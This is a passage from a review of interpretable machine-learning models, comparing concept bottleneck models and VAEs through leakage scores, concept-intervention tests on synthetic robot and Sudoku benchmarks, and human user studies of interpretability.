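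These concept scores are hard to interpret. The paper reports them as areas under the ROC curve (AUC), where guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.31 would then mean that the model usually ranked images in the wrong order, and reversing its rankings would give 0.69. The scores look more like areas under a precision–recall curve, where guessing gives the proportion of positive labels. The order of the models is more useful here than the scores themselves.

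The leakage score doesn't rank the models consistently. To compute it, the researchers sorted the concepts from least to most related to the task. They trained linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, and averaged how much better the classifiers did with predicted concepts than with true ones. VLG-CBM leaked least on 3dshapes and second most on CelebA. Its low leakage on 3dshapes doesn't show that it learned better concepts, because it scored only 0.52 on the task and its concepts contained hardly any information to leak.

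On CUB, the ordinary CBM leaked most and the others almost nothing. The usual class-level labels would explain part of this, because a fairly small number of them already identifies many species, which leaves predicted concepts little room to identify species better. LF-CBM scored 0.68 on the task with a leakage of 0.01, but its concepts were very poor, so the low leakage is not a reason to trust them as explanations.

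Debole and colleagues left out DN-CBM because they couldn't give it the fixed list of concepts. DN-CBM first finds its concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each image by a few active units from a large set, and names them afterwards. A future comparison could include DN-CBM by using labelled images to match its units to the listed concepts, as researchers do for a VAE's codes.

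### Which findings recur

Some of these findings appear in several studies with different methods and scores, but others come from one study or change with the dataset or score.

| Finding | Evidence | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBMs with full concept labels represent the concepts better than VAEs without labels or CBMs with generated labels | Kazhdan and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, Debole and colleagues | recurs across accuracy, OIS, NIS and DCI; the comparison with VAEs covers only synthetic images |
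| Good task predictions don't require good concepts | Kazhdan and colleagues, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, Debole and colleagues | recurs on synthetic images and photographs |
| Adding a VAE to a CBM hardly changes task accuracy | Marconato and colleagues, Sinha and colleagues | recurs on dSprites and CelebA; slightly lower accuracy on AwA2 |
| VAEs learn concepts that change few pixels less well | Kazhdan and colleagues, and the earlier work on pixel distances | recurs on several synthetic datasets |
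| Adding a VAE to a CBM improves alignment | Marconato and colleagues | one study and one score, on three datasets |
| Concept whitening is as impure as unsupervised methods | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | depends on the score (OIS), and perhaps on the short training |
| Unsupervised VAEs are purer than pair-trained ones | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | true for OIS, reversed for NIS |
| CBMs need labels for almost 40% of the images | Kazhdan and colleagues | depends on the size of the reduced datasets |
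| CBMs with generated labels leak more than ordinary CBMs | Debole and colleagues | depends on the dataset: true of all four on CelebA, two of four on 3dshapes and none on CUB |

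## Testing whether correcting concepts improves predictions

The published comparisons mostly score a representation as the model produced it. An intervention test asks what happens when someone changes it: if a person corrects the concepts that a model got wrong, does the model predict the label better? The test has five steps:

1. Run the model on test images and record its task accuracy without corrections.
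2. Choose up to $b$ concepts for each image.
3. Replace their predicted values with correct ones and leave the rest alone.
4. Recompute the label from the edited list.
5. Repeat for larger $b$ and plot task accuracy against $b$.

The edit changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may be strongly associated with arthritis without causing it. Correcting the swelling concept can improve the predicted grade even if reducing the swelling would not help the joint. They also point out that the test needs a real bottleneck, because if a network predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same image, editing a concept doesn't change the predicted label.

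### Choices that change the curve

The simplest way to choose which concepts to correct is at random, but this wastes corrections. In the eight-class dSprites task, only three of the five concepts affect the class of any one image, so on average two in five random corrections can't help. Shin, Jo and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) that an informed rule can cut the task error more than tenfold with the same number of corrections. They also consider correcting related concepts as a group, which suits a person who can answer every question about a wing after looking at it once.

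Skirzyński and colleagues choose the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the prediction. For a set of concepts $S$, they compute

$$\mathrm{resp}(S) = \sum_{a} p(a)\,\mathbb{1}[\hat y_a \neq \hat y],$$

where $a$ runs over the possible answers, $p(a)$ is the model's own probability for each answer, and $\hat y_a$ is the label that would result. Suppose a model gives "has knees" a probability of 0.45, and the label would flip if the answer were yes. The score is 0.45, above their threshold of 0.2, so they ask for a correction. If the model gives "has antennae" a probability of 0.98 and the label would flip without them, the score is only 0.02. The rule therefore misses concepts that the model gets wrong with high confidence.

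The corrections usually come from the dataset's labels, not from a person. This makes the test easier to run but can overstate the model's performance. With CUB's class-level labels, for example, a "correction" can supply the belly colour of a bird whose belly is hidden in the photograph.

Finally, the researcher has to decide which number stands for "present". A CBM with probabilities in its bottleneck has an obvious answer, 1, but other models don't:

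- If the bottleneck contains raw scores (*logits*), researchers often use the 95th percentile of that concept's scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent".
- A CEM replaces the concept's vector with a learned vector for "present" or "absent".
- *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which edits generated images instead of predicting labels, swaps the scores of the two answers. The values then stay in their usual range.
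- The energy-based CBM (ECBM), which Xu, Qin and colleagues introduced in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), also updates the concepts that are correlated with the corrected one.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a fixed amount to every concept that the labels mark as present. On CUB, this raised accuracy from 76.5% to 83.2%. It fixed 61% of the errors but also made 10% of the correct predictions wrong. About 14% of all the birds therefore gained a correct label and nearly 8% lost one, but a curve of average accuracy shows only the net gain.

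### Probabilities and raw scores

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues showed how much the form of the bottleneck can matter. They trained two CBMs on dSprites with independent factors. One passed raw scores to the label predictor, while the other first used a sigmoid function to convert each score to a probability between 0 and 1. The two models had fairly similar concept and task accuracy, with the raw-score model slightly ahead.

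The researchers then corrected randomly chosen concepts, setting them to 0 or 1 in the sigmoid model and to the 5th or 95th percentile in the raw-score model. Task accuracy rose in the sigmoid model but fell significantly in the raw-score model, even though every correction was true. The raw-score model also had considerably higher impurity by both OIS and NIS.

An invented example shows how impurity could cause this. Suppose a model's score for "small" is about 2 for small squares and about 6 for small hearts, and the 95th percentile is 6. Setting a small square's score to 6 confirms that it is small, but also makes the input look like a heart's. A sigmoid turns the two scores into 0.88 and 0.998, so setting the square's value to 1 changes it much less.

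The percentiles alone might have caused the harm, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also compared two raw-score models that differed only in the size of the label predictor. Corrections helped the model with the larger predictor, so percentiles don't always do harm. Corrections harmed the model with the smaller predictor, and that model again had higher impurity. But the evidence comes from two pairs of models, and a very small label predictor may handle extreme inputs badly for reasons other than impurity. The evidence supports running an intervention test whenever impurity is high, but it is too weak to predict the test's result from an impurity score.

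### Robots with a known rule

On real data, a flat curve could come from the model, the labels or an incomplete concept list. Skirzyński and colleagues built two synthetic benchmarks to separate these causes. The first contains 7,680 cartoon robots of two made-up types, Glorps and Drents. A robot gets six points each for a closed mouth, round body, round head, antennae and triangular ears, and eight for pointy feet. It loses three points for knees and two for elbows. Robots with more than 16.5 points are nearly always Glorps.

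A robot with a closed mouth, a round body and a round head but none of the other features has 18 points, so it is probably a Glorp. If it also had knees, it would have 15 points and would probably be a Drent. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, too small for the concept detectors to identify knees reliably.

The benchmark is meant for decision support, where an expert can check concepts but can't easily judge the label. Skirzyński and colleagues measure the *gain* over a black box, an ordinary network that goes straight from image to label:

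$$\text{Gain} = \text{accuracy of the corrected CBM} - \text{accuracy of the black box}.$$

The black box reached 88% accuracy. The table shows the CBM's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten seeds, when every correction was right. "All" means every concept of each robot the selection rule picked.

| Concepts | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts of the rule, without elbows | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
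| Concepts found from a sample | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| The same concepts, labelled by CLIP | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Concepts written by a language model | 72.7 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 64.1 |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2 | 71.1 | 68.6 | 68.4 |

With the true concepts, the gain was about 4 points. Nearly all of the CBM's rise came from one correction per robot, and the published rule explains why. If all combinations of body parts are equally common, the best prediction depends on the knees for about 31% of robots. A model that has the correct values for everything except elbows can reach 93%. If it guesses the knees at random and uses the guess, it falls to 84%, almost exactly the CBM's starting score. If it ignores the knees, it can still reach 91%.

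Knowing about knees therefore adds only about 2 points. The rest of the rise comes from undoing the harm of relying on a useless detector. An experiment by Skirzyński and colleagues supports this calculation. When they forced the weight on knees to zero, the CBM became more accurate before corrections, but its gain from correcting everything fell from about 8 points to between 1 and 2. A steep intervention curve can therefore mean that the model started badly, so papers should report where a curve starts and ends as well as how far it rises.

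The black box is also a fairly weak baseline here, since it gets no information from the expert. Testing a network that receives the expert's answer about knees as an extra input would show how much of the 4 points comes from the bottleneck and how much from the additional information.

### When the list lacks a concept

In practice, researchers don't know the true concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues imitated this by training only on robots with six of the ten kinds of foot. Someone listing concepts from that sample would write down the six kinds, not the more general distinction between pointy and flat. In the test set, 40% of robots had a kind of foot not on the list. All six foot concepts are false for these robots, so the concepts can't be used to tell whether their feet are pointy, which is worth more points than any other feature.

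With every concept corrected, the CBM correctly classified 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 92% of the others. Its overall accuracy was still about 2 points below the black box's. Correcting the listed concepts cannot add one that is missing from the list.

A CEM, which can carry information beyond the listed concepts, reached 88.1% with up to three corrections, about the same as the black box. Its vectors contained the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a simple classifier trained on those robots recovered it with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on familiar feet recovered it with between 30% and 90% accuracy, depending on the seed. The shape was therefore encoded in a form that a label predictor trained on familiar feet couldn't use reliably.

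### Who makes the corrections

Skirzyński and colleagues also replaced the perfect corrections with those of a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept. With the true concepts, one correction raised the CBM to 88.6%, but correcting every concept brought it to only 86.0%. Most of the detectors were probably right more often than this expert, so the extra corrections introduced errors.

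A language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) also gave about 80% correct answers, but its corrections helped far less. Over both human-chosen concept sets, it recovered 11% of the improvement that perfect corrections brought, compared with 42% for the expert. Its answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were only guesses. When the researchers swapped only the two sets of answers about knees, the ranking reversed. Single corrections from the language model now brought the CBM to 88.5%, and those from the expert brought it to 84.0%. The average accuracy of the person or system supplying corrections is therefore a poor guide to how much the corrections help, which depends on accuracy on the concepts that the CBM gets wrong.

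### When true corrections do harm

In the last three rows of the robot table, accurate corrections made the predictions worse. These rows use a label-free CBM, which gets its concept scores from CLIP, so both the model and the labels differ from those of the ordinary CBM. But ProbCBM and ECBM, which kept their architectures, also lost accuracy on all three sets. The CEM changed very little, partly because the selection rule selected only about 5% of its robots.

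To find the cause, Skirzyński and colleagues "corrected" each model with its own answers. If a model gave a concept a score of 0.7, for example, they treated the answer as yes and replaced the score with the value for "present". This never changes the model's yes-or-no answer, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the score itself.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the robots the rule selected, averaged over the three correction budgets. The last column is the effect of the true answers minus the effect of the model's own answers, which leaves the value of the correct information.

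| Concepts | Model | Own answers | True answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | CBM | 0.0 | +25.4 | 25.4 |
| | CEM | −16.4 | +18.0 | 34.4 |
| | ProbCBM | −15.3 | +3.2 | 18.5 |
| | ECBM | −11.2 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| Labelled by CLIP | Label-free CBM | −11.3 | −14.7 | −3.4 |
| | CEM | −3.6 | −1.0 | 2.6 |
| | ProbCBM | −13.8 | −9.7 | 4.1 |
| | ECBM | −44.5 | −43.2 | 1.3 |

With CLIP's labels, replacing concept scores with the models' own yes-or-no answers harmed predictions about as much as replacing them with the true answers. Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that the models relied on information leaked into the scores, which any replacement destroys. Using its own answers did not harm the ordinary CBM's predictions, because its label predictor already receives yes-or-no values.

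The self-answer test needs no labels beyond those for measuring accuracy, so it is easy to add to any intervention study. However, it can't separate leakage from ordinary uncertainty. A score of 0.6 indicates that the concept is doubtful, which the label predictor can use, and setting the score to "present" removes this information along with any leakage. The ECBM also loses accuracy for a more specific reason: it predicts the label from the image until the first correction and from the concepts afterwards.

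Tapli and colleagues found that linear concept models can stay accurate with meaningless concept names, which helps explain the label-free CBM's result. When a concept's name is meaningless, there is little reason to expect that setting its score to the "true" value will improve the prediction.

Two real datasets gave a similar contrast. On Derm7pt, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a CBM trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. A label-free CBM started at 69.7%, fell to about 60% after a few corrections, and ended at 68.8% once every concept was corrected. On 25 species of CUB, full correction raised the CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free CBM from 84.8% to 44.5%. The CUB figures come from a single seed, but the gap is very large. Even after full correction, the CBM with human labels was less accurate on CUB than the label-free CBM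 without any correction, so a model that responds well to corrections isn't always the more accurate choice.

### Sudoku boards and the work a model saves

Skirzyński and colleagues' other benchmark is about automation. A model classifies an image of a completed, partly handwritten Sudoku board as valid or invalid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that row, column or block contains every digit exactly once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true.

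The model may defer a board to a person when its probability of validity is too close to 50%. *Coverage* is the share of boards it decides. The researchers set the threshold on validation boards so that at least 99% of the decisions there are right, and then measure

$$\text{WorkSaved} = \text{coverage} - \text{average share of concepts a person checks}.$$

With legible images (50 pixels per cell), the CBM decided 79.8% of boards without help. When a person checked up to three concepts on each deferred board, coverage rose to 84.0%. Subtracting 2.1 points for the work of checking leaves 81.9% of the work saved. The table gives the percentage of work saved, averaged over ten seeds.

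| Model | 50 pixels: no checks | Up to 3 | All | 10 pixels: no checks | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 79.8 | 81.9 | 74.5 | 58.8 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| CEM | 72.5 | 80.5 | 86.1 | 36.4 | 41.6 | 53.4 |
| ProbCBM | 79.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 26.5 |
| ECBM | 53.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 34.5 | 54.0 | 43.4 |
| Black box | 2.6 | – | – | 4.3 | – | – |

The standard errors for the concept models range from about 2 to 15 points, so the table doesn't support ranking them. Their lead over the black box is much larger. Skirzyński and colleagues think the concept models lead because they can learn the constraints separately from the rule that combines them. The concept models also had far more supervision. All the models trained on 600 boards, but the concept models had 27 extra labels per board, or 16,200 in total. Training a black box on many more boards would show how much of the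 lead comes from those labels.

Checking more concepts didn't always save more work. Even with all 27 concepts set to their true values, the CBM's label predictor gave boards with two violated constraints an average probability of 0.89 of being valid, so 42% of the deferred boards at 50 pixels stayed deferred. The predictor is a logistic regression that adds up the concepts, and two violations among 27 probably changed the total too little. When people know the rule, they can write it into the model. In a separate test with 30% of the training labels flipped, a CBM with the written rule lost no accuracy, while a learned label predictor lost about five points and the black box about twenty.

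### How 27 concepts magnify small errors

If each concept has an independent error rate of ε, the chance of at least one error on a board is

$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{27}.$$

At ε = 1%, the detectors would get at least one of the 27 concepts wrong on 24% of boards. To get all 27 right on 99% of boards, they would need a per-concept error rate below 0.04%. The table compares the formula with the CBM's results.

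| Image quality | Concept accuracy | Boards with an error: formula | Boards with an error: measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels per cell | 97.5% | 50% | 25.4% |
| 10 pixels per cell | 92.3% | 89% | 58.7% |

The measured shares of boards with an error are lower because errors cluster, and one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once. Boards with errors averaged about 2.7 wrong concepts at 50 pixels and 3.5 at 10 pixels, which leaves more boards with none. Even so, a drop of about 5 points in concept accuracy more than doubled the share of boards with an error.

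A wrong concept doesn't always lead to a wrong label. An invalid board violates at least two constraints, so a model that misses one violation can still label the board correctly by detecting another. On a valid board, a single falsely detected violation is enough to make the board look invalid. Average concept accuracy therefore means something different for this task than for a task such as the robots, where the rule adds up evidence from several concepts and can often produce the right label despite a mistake in one.

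Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks to diagnose models, not to rank them. They expect a finding to carry over to a real task if that task involves the same mechanism, such as checking a form that is valid only when every section is complete. They warn that the absolute accuracies and savings may be lower on real tasks, because the synthetic tasks are simpler.

### An equivalent test for VAEs

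To run the same test on a VAE, researchers would first match each concept to a code using labelled images, then train a small network to predict the task label from all the codes. To correct a concept, they would set its code to a typical value for the correct answer, such as the median among labelled images with that answer, and predict the label again. They should give the CBM they compare it with the same number of labels and the same selection rule, and run the self-answer test on both models.

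Nobody seems to have published a test that corrects matched VAE codes and compares the result with a CBM's. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues predicted the task label from VAE codes, but they ran interventions only on CBMs. Sinha and colleagues came closer with CoLiDR, but they corrected its combined concepts rather than the VAE codes.

Such a test would directly show when codes mix concepts. If two codes mix hue and size through a 45-degree rotation, raising hue by 1 without changing size requires changing both codes. Changing only the first code, by the required 0.71, raises hue and size by 0.5 each, so the label predictor receives half of the hue correction and an unwanted change in size.

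Changing a single code can fail even when codes don't mix factors. Suppose a VAE stores hue in two codes, as a point on a circle, with red at (1, 0) and green at (−0.5, 0.87). Changing only the first code from red's value to green's gives (−0.5, 0), which lies inside the circle and matches no hue, so the researcher would have to set both codes together. Mahon and colleagues found that most of the information about a factor can survive the loss of its matched code, which suggests that in β-VAE, too, the unedited codes would still encode the old value.

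With a VAE, unlike an ordinary CBM, the researcher can decode the edited codes and look at the resulting picture. If setting the "size" code produces a larger object of the same hue, but the predicted label is still wrong, the fault is probably in the label predictor. If the hue changes too, the fault is in the code.

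## Testing whether people understand the representations

A model can pass a simulated intervention test without anyone understanding it. A high disentanglement score shows that the codes match the generator's factors. Benchmark papers often make two further assumptions without stating them, and both need evidence about people. They assume that these factors match concepts people already have, and that people can therefore understand and use the model.

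### Where factors and human concepts differ

The ten hues in 3dshapes are 36 degrees apart on the colour wheel, but colour names don't divide the wheel evenly. Most English speakers would probably call the hues at 108 and 144 degrees green, while the step from 0 to 36 degrees goes from red to orange. A code that follows the hue setting exactly gets a perfect disentanglement score, but a user still has to find out which of its values mean "green". The code also puts red at one end of its range and a pinkish red at the other, although the two look alike.

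Position has a similar problem, because "left of" often relates two objects. In XYSquares, the red square is left of the green one if its x position is smaller. A model with a separate code for each of the six position factors has a DCI disentanglement of 1, but a user has to compare two codes to tell which square is on the left. A single code for the difference between the two x positions would show this directly. That code depends equally on two of the six factors, so its DCI disentanglement is only 1 − ln 2/ln 6 = 0.61.

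Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, treat interpretability as communication with a particular person. In their earlier work on GlanceNets, they compared codes with the generator's factors. Here they compare codes with the person's own concepts, which can differ from those factors. For example, a colour-blind person may see no difference between two wavelengths that the generator sets separately, and most people recognise the redness of a ripe apple but not the biological processes behind it.

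To define alignment, they imagine giving the person a knob for each concept and a display of the model's codes. If turning the "size" knob moves one code in a predictable way, the person can name that code "size". Formally, each code $M_j$ that is meant to be interpretable must satisfy

$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $H_{\pi(j)}$ is a single human concept and $N_j$ is independent noise. As with GlanceNets, the average value of $M_j$ must also always rise, or always fall, as the concept increases. Marconato and colleagues prove that depending on a single concept is equivalent to disentanglement.

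Some concepts need a looser definition, in which a group of codes matches a group of concepts. For example, a model may store an object's position in polar coordinates, as long as a person can anticipate how the codes will change. A mixture of nose shape and sky colour would be much harder to follow. Which mixtures people can follow depends on their knowledge and cognitive limits, so Marconato and colleagues suggest testing this in user studies. They also find that no existing metric suits these groups of codes and concepts.

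Even with perfect alignment, people can misread an explanation because they are inattentive or have too much information. Perfect alignment isn't strictly necessary for understanding either, since a model that sorts apples by ripeness needs an aligned code for "red" but not for "blue". The theory identifies what disentanglement scores leave out, but measuring how much the omission matters to users requires experiments.

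### Reproducing a picture with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested this with a task in which people control a model's codes:

1. The program draws two code vectors at random and decodes both. One result is the target and the other is the starting picture.
2. The participant moves one slider per code, and the starting picture changes immediately.
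3. The participant succeeds when the two pictures overlap by at least 90% (75% for handwritten digits). The screen shows the current percentage throughout.
4. After 30 seconds of active effort (45 for digits), the participant may skip the target.

The researchers expected people who understood the sliders to finish more targets with less error. They also recorded response time, how far the sliders moved and how difficult participants found the task.

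They used dSprites and Sinelines, a dataset of 64-point curves, each the sum of a straight line and a sine wave. Its five factors are the line's slope and intercept and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase. For each dataset they compared a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose sliders controlled the true factors. Fifteen crowdworkers per dataset tried all three models, with five targets each. In the table, difficulty runs from 1 to 7, and error is the squared difference between the pictures in thousands, accumulated over the attempt.

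| Dataset and model | DCI | MIG | Targets completed | Difficulty | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% | 6.9 | 56 |
| dSprites: VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% | 6.2 | 60 |
| dSprites: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 | 24 |
| Sinelines: autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% | 5.9 | 164 |
| Sinelines: VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% | 4.1 | 60 |
| Sinelines: true factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 | 52 |

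The share of completed targets rose with DCI and MIG on both datasets, which is the best direct evidence that these scores relate to something people can do. The other measures of how people did matched the scores less closely. On Sinelines, people found the VAE about as easy as the true factors, despite its DCI of 0.40. On dSprites, the VAE's error was no lower than the autoencoder's. One volunteer who thought aloud while using the dSprites VAE found that two of its sliders moved the shape diagonally, and had to experiment to position it. The study had only three models per dataset, two of them extreme cases, so it can't show how well a disentanglement score separates two ordinary VAEs.

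Even with the true factors, participants left a quarter of the dSprites targets incomplete. A perfect score therefore doesn't mean people can control a model quickly and accurately.

Another 60 crowdworkers did a task that tested one code at a time. They used example pictures to guess whether a hidden code was low, medium or high in a picture. Half of them saw groups of examples for each level, and half saw rows of pictures in which the code gradually increased. This task didn't reliably distinguish the models. With grouped examples, people were right more often with the true factors than with the autoencoder on dSprites (75% against 61%), but less often on Sinelines (65% against 81%).

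Volunteers' comments help explain the reversal. The volunteers matched the pictures by eye without working out what the code meant, and the autoencoder's examples were sometimes so alike that matching was easy. The true factors included phase, whose lowest and highest values produce almost the same wave. Many disentanglement papers show readers similar rows of pictures, so people may not understand a code that looks clear in a figure.

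Ross and colleagues gave each of 105 crowdworkers one model of the MNIST handwritten digits. With five codes, participants completed 38% of the targets with the autoencoder, 40% with the VAE, 51% with InfoGAN (a disentanglement method without an encoder–decoder pair), 62% with β-TCVAE, and 73% with a β-TCVAE with a separate digit control learned from labels. The last model and the autoencoder differ by about 1.5 standard deviations.

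The researchers conclude that methods that improve disentanglement on synthetic images also make models of real data easier to understand. The evidence is strongest for the model trained with digit labels. β-TCVAE without labels scored 24 points higher than the autoencoder (standard error about 9), and the ordinary VAE scored about the same as the autoencoder.

The differences may be larger than these figures show, because the MNIST results include only people who completed at least one target. With ten codes, 88% of participants did so for the label-trained model but only 42% for the autoencoder. Among those who did, the completion rates were 71% and 35%. If the excluded participants completed nothing, the rates for all participants would be about 62% and 15%.

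Completing a target doesn't prove understanding either. When volunteers couldn't work out what the sliders did, they moved each one until the percentage stopped rising, and one said they could hold a conversation while doing this. However, when ten volunteers labelled the sliders themselves, they often agreed on labels such as "rotation" and "thickness" for the label-trained model, but rarely found any label for the autoencoder's codes. This supports the view that the differences in performance partly reflect understanding.

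### Asking people whether an explanation looks right

The slider test requires a decoder, which an ordinary CBM lacks. User studies of concept models often ask for opinions instead. *Show and Tell* (2025) asks participants to what extent a set of images shares a common concept. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) asks whether an explanation names visible features, describes the image faithfully and has a clear causal link to the prediction. That study shows only images the model classified correctly, so it can't test whether an explanation helps people notice the model's mistakes.

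In *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) collected preferences on a larger scale and used them to check automatic judges. They compared explanations from LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite (the model from Tapli and colleagues) on 100 images each from CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365 (photographs of scenes). Each explanation listed up to five concepts and their contributions to the prediction. Three annotators, mostly students, compared each pair of explanations and chose the more useful one or declared a tie, which gave 2,700 votes on 900 pairs.

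All three annotators gave the same answer for only 31% of pairs. Two of the three agreed for 56%, and there was no majority for 12%.

The automatic judges are five small vision-language models with open weights. Each receives the image, the correct class, the CBM's prediction and the explanation, and rates the explanation from 1 to 9. The benchmark adds the five ratings and rescales the total to a 0–1 scale. For images on which people had a clear preference in every pair, the panel's ratings matched that preference in 70.7% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. With ties included, agreement was 56.9%, compared with 35% by chance.

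The 70.7% agreement is probably a little too high, because the researchers used the same votes to choose this panel and rating scale from 21 alternatives. Agreement rose to 83.3% when the annotators were unanimous, but the percentages for the three datasets suggest that this is 20 of 24 pairs, from only eight images. Even if the pairs were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 64% to 93%.

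The panel then ranked five CBMs:

| Model | CUB | ImageNet-100 | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 0.74 | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| LF-CBM | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 0.37 | – |

V2C-CBM was the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 but came last in the ranking, so the ranking doesn't only measure accuracy. But the human study didn't include CaBM or V2C-CBM, which came first and last, respectively, on both datasets that included them. CaBM derives its concepts from written captions, and language models might rate that style more highly than people would. CaBM and the benchmark also share three authors. A few hundred human comparisons that include CaBM would show whether people also rank it first.

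Replacing people with such judges carries further risks. Developers can tune explanations to score well with the panel, and any preference the judges share will affect the whole ranking. When Karadag and colleagues asked judges to compare two explanations directly, swapping their order changed the answer in 17% to 33% of cases, so the benchmark rates each explanation separately.

Even if judges agreed perfectly with people, their preferences would show only that an explanation is plausible, not that it is faithful to the model or helps anyone use it. For example, if a CBM predicted "black wings" from the species without using the wings, both people and judges would still rate that explanation highly.

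### Whether concepts help people decide

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) measured people's decisions instead. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person saw ten items and received one of four kinds of support. The CBMs used six concepts and were right on eight of the ten items.

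| Support | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

The bird study avoided two common problems with CUB. The researchers trained the concept predictor on the other 198 species, so it could not have memorised the concept labels of these two. They also checked by hand that all six concepts were visible in every test photograph.

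Support from a CBM clearly helped in both studies. Showing concepts along with the predicted label added only 2 to 4 points over the label alone, and none of these overall differences was statistically significant. A small benefit remains possible, because the bird study, with ten items per person and about 85 people per group, could reliably detect only differences of 5 points or more. On emails that the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts but couldn't change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047).

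Bogani and colleagues also report that interactive concepts beat the label alone on sparrows, 86% against 79%. That comparison excludes the 35% of the interactive group who never changed a concept. Those who remained may have been more motivated, and the label-only group had no equivalent exclusion. The researchers doubt that motivation explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion made no difference for emails. But the tasks differ in other ways, so comparing the full groups (83% against 79%, p = 0.64) is safer.

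Participants changed 33% of the wrong concept values for sparrows and 22% for emails. They also changed 5% and 9% of the correct values, respectively. An intervention curve based on correcting every wrong concept therefore estimates the gain from an ideal user, but actual users may correct only a minority of a model's errors.

Earlier studies were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Furby and colleagues with 13 people per group. It found some benefit from changing concepts in a Blackjack task, particularly when the model was less accurate. The study had no group without support, so it couldn't measure how much the model itself helped.

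### A human test for both families

None of these studies compared a VAE with a CBM. On 3dshapes, researchers could do so by adapting the slider task:

- *Pictures.* Both models need a decoder of the same design, trained on their frozen representations. The CBM should predict every value of each factor, so that its decoder can redraw the image. The targets should show the same scenes for both models.
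- *Controls.* Each model gets six. The CBM's 57 outputs form six groups, one per factor, and the VAE has six codes. If the VAE has more codes, participants should see them all, since picking the best six with labels would give it extra help.
- *Names.* The CBM's controls have names and the VAE's don't. One group of participants should use both models without names. Another should see names on both, with labelled images used to match the VAE's codes to factors.
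- *Feedback.* Participants should not see the percentage of overlap until they submit an answer, so that they can't succeed just by watching it rise.

A plain autoencoder and a model with the true factors would set the low and high ends of the scale. Participants should do a second task, in which the model sometimes predicts the wrong class and they have to find and correct the value responsible. A comparison group that sees only the predicted class would show whether the controls help people recognise a wrong prediction.

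The test needs several trained models per method as well as many participants. If completion rates vary between people as much as they did on MNIST, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes roughly 100 participants per group. Groups of 15, as in the slider study, can reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.
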